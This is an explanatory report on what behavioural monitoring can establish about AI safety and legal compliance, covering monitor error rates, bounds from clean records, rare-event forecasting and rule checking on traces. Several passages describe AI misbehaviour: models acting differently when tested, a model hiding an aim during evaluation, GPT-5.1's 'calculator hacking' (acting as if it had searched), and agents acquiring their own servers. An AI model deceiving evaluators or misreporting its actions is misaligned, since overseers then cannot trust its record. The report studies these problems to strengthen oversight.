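# What behavioural monitoring of AI systems can and cannot establish about safety and compliance

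## What behavioural monitoring is and what it is asked to prove

Behavioural monitoring of an AI system means observing and recording what the system outputs and does, to judge it without looking at its internal workings. Software engineers watched running programs for crashes and slow responses long before modern AI existed. AI systems give them more to watch, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and no test before release covers everything the public will later type into it. Companies monitor to find faults, and some are also legally required to do so once a product is on sale. Their records may reach certifiers and regulators.

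Writers use the word "monitoring" for many activities. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies it to any type of measurement of a system after release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature also extends it to performance tracking during training and to red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke failures. The paper itself limits the term to data collection after deployment that lets an organisation detect an incident and understand its causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, adds a standard of comparison, with overseers observing behaviour against a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional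 norm. A company that stores every conversation but compares none of them with anything cannot yet conclude anything from them.

### An invented example: the bank's assistant

In an invented example, a bank offers its customers an assistant that handles 100,000 queries a month. The assistant quotes fees and interest rates, explains loan terms and can block a lost card. A software company built the assistant around a language model that it rents from an AI developer, and sells the product to banks under its own name.

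In the terms of the European Union's AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. That copy predates *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation.

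No single party sees everything the assistant does or causes. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the hosts that make a model available, the companies that build applications on it, the users, and the people affected by its use, and each group holds different information. In the bank's case, the AI developer can see the volume of requests, the software company can see the prompts, and the bank can see the complaints. A customer who missed a payment because of a wrong answer may be the only person who knows about the harm.

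### How it differs from testing, inspection and audit

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a system before release. The tester chooses the questions, often knows the right answers in advance, and can stage rare or dangerous situations. Once the system is in use, customers choose the questions, and no one has prepared correct answers to compare with the system's. Monitoring is therefore more realistic than testing but less controlled. Both produce records of behaviour, so any limit on what behaviour can reveal applies to both. Testing has the added difficulty that some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

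Inspecting a model's internals means examining the computations that lead to an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists separate points at which a deployer can monitor: hardware, user interactions, inputs and outputs, internal computations, and the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its final answer. Chain of thought is hard to classify because a monitor can read it like any other text, without access to the model's internals, yet people read it as evidence of how the model reached its answer. The report warns that such monitoring can become unreliable when developers optimise a system using a monitor's scores.

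An audit of paperwork examines documents such as risk assessments, test reports and written procedures. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a scale of access that puts documentation on its own level, separate from behaviour and from the model's internals. An auditor could confirm that the bank has a procedure for correcting wrong fee quotes without reading any conversations, and a reviewer could read thousands of conversations without learning whether the procedure exists. The two activities overlap in practice, since auditors may ask for monitoring records. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how auditing and monitoring differ, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between them as an open question.

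### The parts of a monitoring system

Monitoring begins with a log made up of traces, each a time-ordered record of the inputs, outputs and actions in one run of a system. For one of the bank's conversations, a useful trace would hold the customer's messages, the model version, any documents the assistant looked up, its replies, and any action such as blocking a card. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational context, including changes to the system's design after release and the approvals behind them. Gaps in the log are hard to fill later. If the bank keeps the quoted fee but discards the fee table in force that day, a reviewer cannot tell from the log whether the quote was right. Fuller logs also hold more personal data, and removing it can remove detail that an investigator needs.

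Someone must then decide which traces to examine. At three minutes per conversation, one person would need 5,000 hours to read a month of the bank's conversations. Providers therefore monitor in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast automatic classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower and more expensive ones analyse whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of the accumulated logs are meant to catch patterns that both missed. The way traces are selected limits what they can show. A random sample supports an estimate of the failure rate across all the conversations it was drawn from. Reading a sample of complaints turns up more failures per hour, but can't establish that rate on its own.

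Most monitoring tools also need an investigator who already has a kind of misbehaviour in mind. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system for the earlier step of finding out what to look for. The system shows a human reviewer candidate behaviours without predicting whether they are misbehaviour, and its developers judge it by how many actions the reviewer must examine before finding a confirmed problem.

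The monitor is the person, program or model that reads traces and flags failures. A simple program can check whether a reply contains a full account number. A second language model, acting as a judge, can assess whether a reply answered the question. Evaluating a monitor requires the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each case, and two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real failures the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable cases it leaves unflagged.

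Both numbers matter because failures are usually rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 monthly answers are wrong, and that the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 900 of the wrong answers and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 acceptable answers, which is 4,950. The bank receives 5,850 flags, of which about 15% are real, and a manager who took the flag rate for the failure rate would believe that 5.85% of answers were wrong when the true figure is 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, for imperfect diagnostic tests:

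true failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the bank's numbers, this gives 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper counts a correct answer as the positive case, so "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. In its example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, so the raw scores overstate a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understate it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

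The correction works only if the bank knows its monitor's sensitivity and specificity, which it has to estimate from cases that people have labelled. In one setting that Lee and colleagues examine, the confidence interval for accuracy stays wider than ten percentage points until there are about 200 human labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies. Human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an evaluator who treats them as the truth measures only how often the judge agrees with the human. The evaluator can correct for this too, given the human error rate and the assumption that the human and the judge err independently. That assumption fails if the same confident wrong answer fools them both.

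Responding to a flag is separate from raising it. Staff first sort false alarms from real incidents and assign a severity. Gaube and colleagues call the next step intervention and place it at three levels. An employee at the bank might correct one customer's quote. The software company's engineers might trace a run of such errors to an outdated fee table and replace it, and a compliance officer might order a change because the errors breach a regulation.

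A monitor can detect a problem without triggering any response. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent, deployed by their own company, that takes food and drink orders. They ran scripted conversations through it and had people review the full transcripts. In one batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic gate, the component that passes or fails a conversation, failed none. The language model acting as judge wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate reacted only when the agent crashed, failed to reply or broke a fixed check, and it was not connected to the judge's scores or notes. Its zero failures were therefore not evidence that the agent was free of defects. The study covers one product at one company, but the fault is not specific to food orders.

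Organisations learn about some problems from people rather than automatic monitors. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. The data are old, nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of the incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments rather than bad answers. Even so, the figures are a good reason to treat a complaints line as part of the monitoring system.

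### Six claims that a record may have to support

People draw very different conclusions from the same log. The table lists six, each with an example that might come up at the bank.

| Claim | Version at the bank |
|---|---|
| A failure happened | The assistant quoted a customer the wrong overdraft fee on 3 March. |
| Failures are rarer than some rate | The assistant misstates a fee in fewer than one answer in 1,000. |
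| Answers are true | What the assistant tells customers about their loans is correct. |
| A rule was obeyed | The assistant gave every warning that the law requires. |
| No hidden aim exists | The assistant is not covertly steering customers towards products that profit the provider. |
| The system should be approved | The assistant may go on answering customers without a human check. |

The claim that a failure happened is about a single event, so one trace and the right fee table can settle it, and good answers elsewhere don't count against it. A claim about a rate also covers conversations that nobody has examined, usually including future ones. It therefore depends on how the bank drew its sample, how often its monitor errs, and whether the customers and the system stay the same.

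Checking whether an answer is true requires comparing it with something outside the conversation. A reviewer can't tell a wrong fee from a right one by reading the trace alone, and a question about tax on an inheritance may need a specialist. Checking whether the system obeyed a rule requires interpreting the rule first. If the rule requires warnings, someone must decide which conversations need one and what wording is enough. The check may also depend on facts missing from the trace, such as the customer's age.

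The claim that a system has no hidden aim concerns a latent property, one that belongs to the system's inner workings and need not show in any given output. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural evidence is enough to show that a model has some capability, or to put bounds on bias, but not to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They reason that a model hiding an aim during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Their position paper supports this distinction by argument rather than measurement.

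Whoever has the authority to approve a system must decide by weighing its errors against its benefits and against the alternative, which at the bank might be a telephone queue, and is then accountable for the result. Two people can agree on every fact in the log and still disagree about whether to approve the system.

These claims are easy to confuse in conversation. "No incidents this month" on a dashboard means only that the monitor raised no flags that anyone confirmed, but a board member may take it to mean that the assistant is accurate, lawful and fit to keep using.

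### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report already mentioned, is the fullest public account of how practitioners see these problems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 people from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 attendees. These counts add up to 216, although the methods appendix puts the total at over 250. Rao and colleagues thank about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from an initial 23, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

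The result is six monitoring categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers transparency to users and the quality of what they receive. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws, standards and other directives. Large-scale impacts monitoring checks whether the system promotes human flourishing. The categories divide monitoring by subject, so each can involve several of the six claims. Compliance monitoring at the bank might lead to the finding that the assistant once left out a warning, or to the much larger claim that it never does.

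Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines and standards for methods and tools. One asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial monitoring products. Another said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also lacked good ground-truth data, and a paper in the review describes correct labels for deployed systems as often late, costly or unavailable. Without such labels, an organisation cannot work out its monitor's sensitivity.

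For functionality, people mostly knew what they wanted to track and were looking for better ways to do it. For compliance, Rao and colleagues found that the open difficulty was deciding what to monitor, more than how. That fits the bank's case, where a program can easily count warnings once a lawyer has decided which conversations need one. The evidence for this finding is limited, though, because compliance was among the subjects that both the workshops and the literature covered least.

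NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes the report's main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting expert views. The team did not record the workshops, and its quotations come from notes. It also did not test any monitor against known failures or compare organisations that monitor with those that do not, so the report is evidence of what practitioners find hard but not of how well monitoring works.

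## How much a record without failures proves

Suppose the bank's staff review 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find nothing wrong. The assistant may never make mistakes, or it may get one answer in 5,000 wrong. At that rate, 1,000 answers would contain no mistakes about 82% of the time. A clean record, meaning a set of observations with no failures, can't distinguish between these possibilities. It can only rule out failure rates high enough that the staff should have seen a failure.

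### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that any one answer is wrong, and assume that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. One answer is right with probability 1 − p, so n answers are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

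The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the result for medical studies in 1983, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

The bound for the bank's 1,000 answers is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, the assistant would answer about 300 of its 100,000 monthly queries wrongly. If the staff reviewed all 100,000 answers and found no mistakes, they would know that month had none, and the bound for a later month of the same size would be about three wrong answers.

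The 95% describes the method. A reviewer who applied the rule to many systems would set the bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this assistant has a 95% chance of failing less than 0.3% of the time. That claim would require an assumption about how plausible each failure rate was before testing. The bound is also not a best estimate of the rate. A clean record and a nearly clean one differ less than they seem to, because a single wrong answer among the 1,000 would raise the bound only to about 0.47%.

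*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact formula to the sets of hostile prompts that developers use to test whether a model will produce harmful output. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. The table gives some of Kaur's other figures.

| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm | Clean trials needed for a 95% bound at this rate |
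|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would therefore pass the 520-prompt test more often than not.

### When a clean record is strong evidence

Kaur also asks how far a result should change someone's mind. The measure is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the system is risky, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For a clean record of n cases it is

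[(1 − risky rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. In Kaur's main comparison, the acceptable rate is half the risky one. With 520 clean prompts, a risky rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so the clean record is about 14 times as probable under the acceptable rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still give the risky rate a 44% chance.

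Kaur shows that whether a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean record depends on the failure rates being compared, although critics of safety benchmarks often assume that one failure outweighs any number of clean cases. When the acceptable rate is half the risky one, the two are equally strong evidence at a risky rate of about 0.693/n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that rate is 1.33 in 1,000. Above it, the clean record is the stronger evidence, because a risky system should have produced failures. At a risky rate of 1%, for example, 520 prompts should produce about five. At one in 100,000, even a risky system would be expected to produce none, so a clean record is weak evidence. Above about 2.7 in 1,000, exactly one failure in 520 prompts favours the acceptable rate, because a risky system would probably have failed more often.

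The points above concern how often a system fails. One reproducible failure is enough to show that a system can produce a given output at all, but if that output is rare, a clean record is very weak evidence that the system can't produce it.

An evaluator who wants stronger evidence can enlarge the test, but it often takes fewer resources to make the test better at telling risky systems from acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustrative case, a skilled tester's probing campaign would elicit harm from a risky system 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that if the risky system failed in 1 in 1,000 trials and the acceptable one in 1 in 2,000. A high success rate is not enough to make a good test, because if a campaign succeeds 90%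 of the time against both kinds of system, finding nothing is no evidence of which kind is being tested.

To learn how often a test exposes a fault, the tester must run it on a system known to have the fault. The bank's engineers could load last year's fee table into a copy of the assistant and see whether the reviewers' questions expose the outdated fees. Kaur also warns against overcounting trials, since a tester who chooses each of 100 probes based on the previous reply has run only one.

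Very rare harms require impractically large samples. Even 100,000 independent trials without a failure would not halve the odds that a system has a given risky failure rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence in such cases. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a missed failure would be, and someone with authority over the decision has to make that judgment.

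### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. If a system runs continuously and fails at a constant rate, T hours without a failure put the 95% upper bound on that rate at about 3/T per hour. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that the reliability required of critical software was often near or beyond what anyone could demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that the discussions behind the earlier paper began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems.

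Supporting that figure by testing alone takes about three billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software, or 34 years for ten thousand copies running in parallel, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two ways around it. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix bugs, but they still require too much testing. Fault-tolerant designs run several separately written versions of a program, on the assumption that the versions fail independently. If they do, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail together. But confirming that assumption by experiment requires observing joint failures, which are as rare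 as the failures the design is supposed to prevent.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

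Evidence from outside the record can lower the number of cases needed. Suppose an engineer knows that the bank's assistant copies fees from a checked table instead of composing them. She therefore thinks there is a 90% chance that its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes it 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 clean answers, Bayes' rule reduces her probability of the hidden fault from 10% to about 4%. A colleague who saw the same record but started with even odds would still put it at 27%.

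The engineer must therefore justify her 90%, perhaps with a code review or the history of similar products. Without any such evidence, one might treat every possible failure rate as equally plausible. A system that has given 1,000 answers without a failure then has only about an even chance of giving another 1,000 without one. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, any practical test covers only a tiny fraction of the hours required, so confidence has to come almost entirely from prior evidence.

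### What the bound assumes

The rule of three holds if the cases are independent and typical of future use, the system stays the same, and reviewers notice every failure. Monitoring of a deployed system seldom meets all these conditions.

Failures at the bank would probably come in groups. An outdated overdraft fee would make many answers about overdrafts wrong without affecting answers about mortgages, so a second answer about overdrafts adds less information than an answer on a new subject. Statisticians approximate this loss of information with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The bank's 1,000 answers then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur raises the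 same concern about benchmarks, whose writers often build many prompts from a few templates.

The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. It therefore leaves out the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that concerns users.

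A prompt that produced an acceptable answer once may produce a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers let its wording vary and sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Paraphrasing a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

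A test's mix of cases can make its overall accuracy misleading even when every verdict is correct. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the classifier's accuracy across the whole population would be 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results by the ratio of cats to dogs, but only if they knew that ratio.

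Weighting can't help with situations that are missing from the sample. If the bank reviews only answers from March, it learns nothing directly about questions that customers ask in the tax season. Kaur makes the formal point that, without an assumption linking test cases to real use, a test without failures places no upper bound on the failure rate in use. In Kaur's measurements, prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

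A model update changes the system that the record describes, so strictly the count of clean answers goes back to zero. If the AI developer replaces the model every three months and the bank reviews 1,000 answers a month, the count for the current version never passes 3,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below 0.1%. A year's 12,000 clean answers would support a bound of 0.025% only if every version had the same failure rate.

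Rates of misbehaviour can differ a good deal between versions of a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used automated graders to measure misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. The median change in rates while a single release was in use was larger than the median change from one release to the next. Revised system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, may account for some of this, and a company that counts only new model versions as changes would miss these revisions.

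Testing whether the old and new versions have the same failure rate takes more cases than bounding the rate of one version. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per version.

Finally, a record can show no failures because the monitor missed them. If a monitor catches a fixed share of failures (its sensitivity) and flags none in n cases, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity). At 50% sensitivity, the bank's 1,000 unflagged answers support a bound of 0.6%. The food-ordering gate described earlier caught none of the defects in one batch, so it could support no useful bound.

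Williams and colleagues allowed for missed failures when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They found none. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at about 0.0004%, but they set it at about 0.003% because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds at once. The evidence that the audit could detect new kinds this reliably was limited. It had retrospectively detected one fairly common behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

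### Agents that act over many steps

Some harms require an agent to complete several steps in order. An agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, for example, might have to obtain an account, pay for a server and install software. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of that step. The agent's success is the dangerous outcome in these tests, so a clean record is one in which it never completes a step.

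Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the value of a clean record depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The record in their example consists of 40 runs, ten at each step of a four-step task, and the agent failed all of them. They calculate how many attempts at single steps the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, their formula covers 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps every step it has passed, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

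If the steps are equally hard, 40 clean runs are consistent with a success probability of up to about 8.8% at each. At that rate, an agent that must pass all four without a failure does so with probability 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a sequence could start at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the agent's chance of completing one is about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs only four successes in total, and its chance is close to 1% after ten attempts.

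Both results depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that the probability of passing a step in deployment never exceeds the probability measured in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The tests do not check this, and a shared cause can make it false. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of starting a campaign with a strategy that works at every step, and otherwise always fails. Separate tests would find a 5% success rate at each of two steps, and multiplying these rates gives 0.25%, but the real chance of passing both steps is 5%.

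Without some limit on such dependence, testing the steps separately has no advantage over testing the whole task, a point Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues draw from Bishop and Povyakalo's work on component tests. For the 40 clean runs, the upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one pass would then be about 9% instead of 1 in 16,600.

The record comes from a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models by Phuong and colleagues. The new calculation shows what that record would prove if the assumptions held. There is some reason to doubt them, since Højmark and colleagues have reported that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

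### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Several research groups have tried to estimate the risk of rare failures without running enough tests to observe them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a bad output, even when all the outputs they sample are acceptable. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale, then extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

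The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and a low forecast gives false reassurance. They worked mainly with Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models. They drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source, so their accuracy figures do not cover changes in what users ask.

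Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm for a given query. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and correct for having used the wrong model. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

The method counts harmless answers as zero and averages over all the answers to estimate the original model's harm rate. Its estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers with no harm would only give an upper bound of 0.6%. But it requires access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents a model through a supplier does not have, and it relies on a second model to recognise harm.

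Williams and colleagues use a method closer to ordinary monitoring. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release. Across 60 comparisons, each covering one type of misbehaviour in one release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

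A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better mainly in the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, where it was closer in 8. A predecessor's record can therefore be useful evidence about a new model, but it is least reliable when an update has changed the behaviour in question.

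Replaying conversations does not remove the limit on sample size. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula at the start of this section, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

For events that rare, the estimation methods are still unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero, while a leading alternative tended to overestimate. The paper's own method had less bias in two of three tests, but all three models were tiny, with one to four layers.

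Developers can also train a model to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour and study them before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this, and no earlier training method beat a simple baseline. The baseline samples the original model until it has collected real examples, then trains the model on them. This training can't start until the behaviour has appeared in ordinary sampling.

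## Which legal rules can be checked from a record of behaviour

A company can estimate how often its system fails only if its reviewers can recognise a failure. When the failure is a breach of law, whether they can recognise it depends on how the law words the duty. One conversation may be enough to show that the bank's assistant read out a customer's address after the customer had asked the bank to delete it, but reviewers cannot tell from any number of conversations whether the bank assessed the risks before launch. The table sorts legal duties by what a reviewer needs in order to recognise a breach. Most of the examples come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data.

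| Kind of duty | Example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on a single action | GDPR Article 5: use no more personal data than the purpose requires | The action, and a list of the data that each purpose requires |
| A required order of events | GDPR Articles 6 and 7: an organisation that relies on consent must have it before using the data | The action, and any consent that came before it |
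| A duty to act later | GDPR Article 12: tell people within one month what the organisation did about their requests | The request, and the log up to the deadline |
| Equal treatment | Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act: no unjustified hiring practice that screens out one sex or race more than another | Many applicants' records, and each applicant's group |
| An open standard | EU AI Act, Article 15: an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems | An accepted interpretation of the word |
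| A duty about documents or process | GDPR Article 35: assess the impact before starting high-risk processing | The assessment and its date |

When a rule limits a single action, the bank can list in advance the data each purpose requires, and a program can check every action against the list. For example, if refunds do not require a date of birth, sending one to the refund tool is a breach.

The record must include the assistant's calls to other software as well as its answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who test whether AI agents follow procedures under pressure, note in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* that an evaluator who examines only outputs can't see an omission such as a skipped consent check. An assistant that skipped the check may send the customer the same reply as one that made it.

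### Checking a consent rule

The GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and consent is one of several. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, turn the consent requirement into a formula that a program can apply to each new event. In a simplified form, for every event i and every purpose p:

uses(i, p) and needs_consent(p) ⇒ consent(j, p) for some j < i

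If event i uses personal data for purpose p, and the organisation needs consent for that purpose, an earlier event j must record that consent. Here is the rule applied to an invented trace from the bank.

| Event | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks about an overdraft fee. | No breach so far |
| 2 | The assistant looks up the account for customer support. | No breach so far: the bank does not rely on consent for support |
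| 3 | The customer writes that they agreed to marketing last week and would like to see loan offers. | No breach so far |
| 4 | The assistant sends a marketing email. | Breach: marketing needs consent, and events 1 to 3 record none |
| 5 | The customer ticks the box that gives consent to marketing. | Still a breach: the email came first |

Whether Event 3 is a violation depends partly on how consent is defined. Kahani and colleagues count consent only when the application's own mechanism records it, such as a tick box, and never infer it from what a user writes. This protects against people who falsely claim to have agreed. But a clear statement can also count as consent under the GDPR, so a lawyer might argue that the customer's message was enough. And if the customer did agree on the bank's website last week, the monitor has raised a false alarm because that consent is missing from its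 trace.

The formula also fails to account for withdrawn consent. It is satisfied if someone recorded consent at any earlier point, even if the customer withdrew it before receiving the marketing email. Article 7 lets people withdraw consent at any time, so the formula must also require that no event between j and i withdraws the consent. A program would apply either version without error, and only someone who knows the law would notice that the first is wrong.

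Some breaches consist of steps that are each permitted. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Either step may be harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. The paper also describes a hypothetical financial firm that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents stay within their own permissions, so a reviewer needs both logs to see that information may have passed to the trading side.

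### What a finite trace can settle

Computer scientists call the consent rule a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. If a system breaks such a rule, it does so at an identifiable event, and nothing later can undo the breach. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in 1985 and showed that any requirement on single traces combines a safety property and a liveness property.

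No finite trace can show a breach of a pure liveness property, which is a rule that requires only that something eventually happen. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. An invoice that has gone unpaid for ten years does not break this rule, because the company could still pay it tomorrow.

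A duty to act can be checked from a record if it has a deadline. If a company must pay within 30 days, an unpaid invoice on day 31 is a breach, so the rule is a safety property. Article 12 of the GDPR gives an organisation one month to tell people what it has done about their requests, and two more months if the requests are complex or numerous. The monitor must therefore know whether the organisation extended the deadline and had grounds to do so. The end of a conversation can also serve as a deadline, for example if the assistant must say that it is a machine before the customer leaves.

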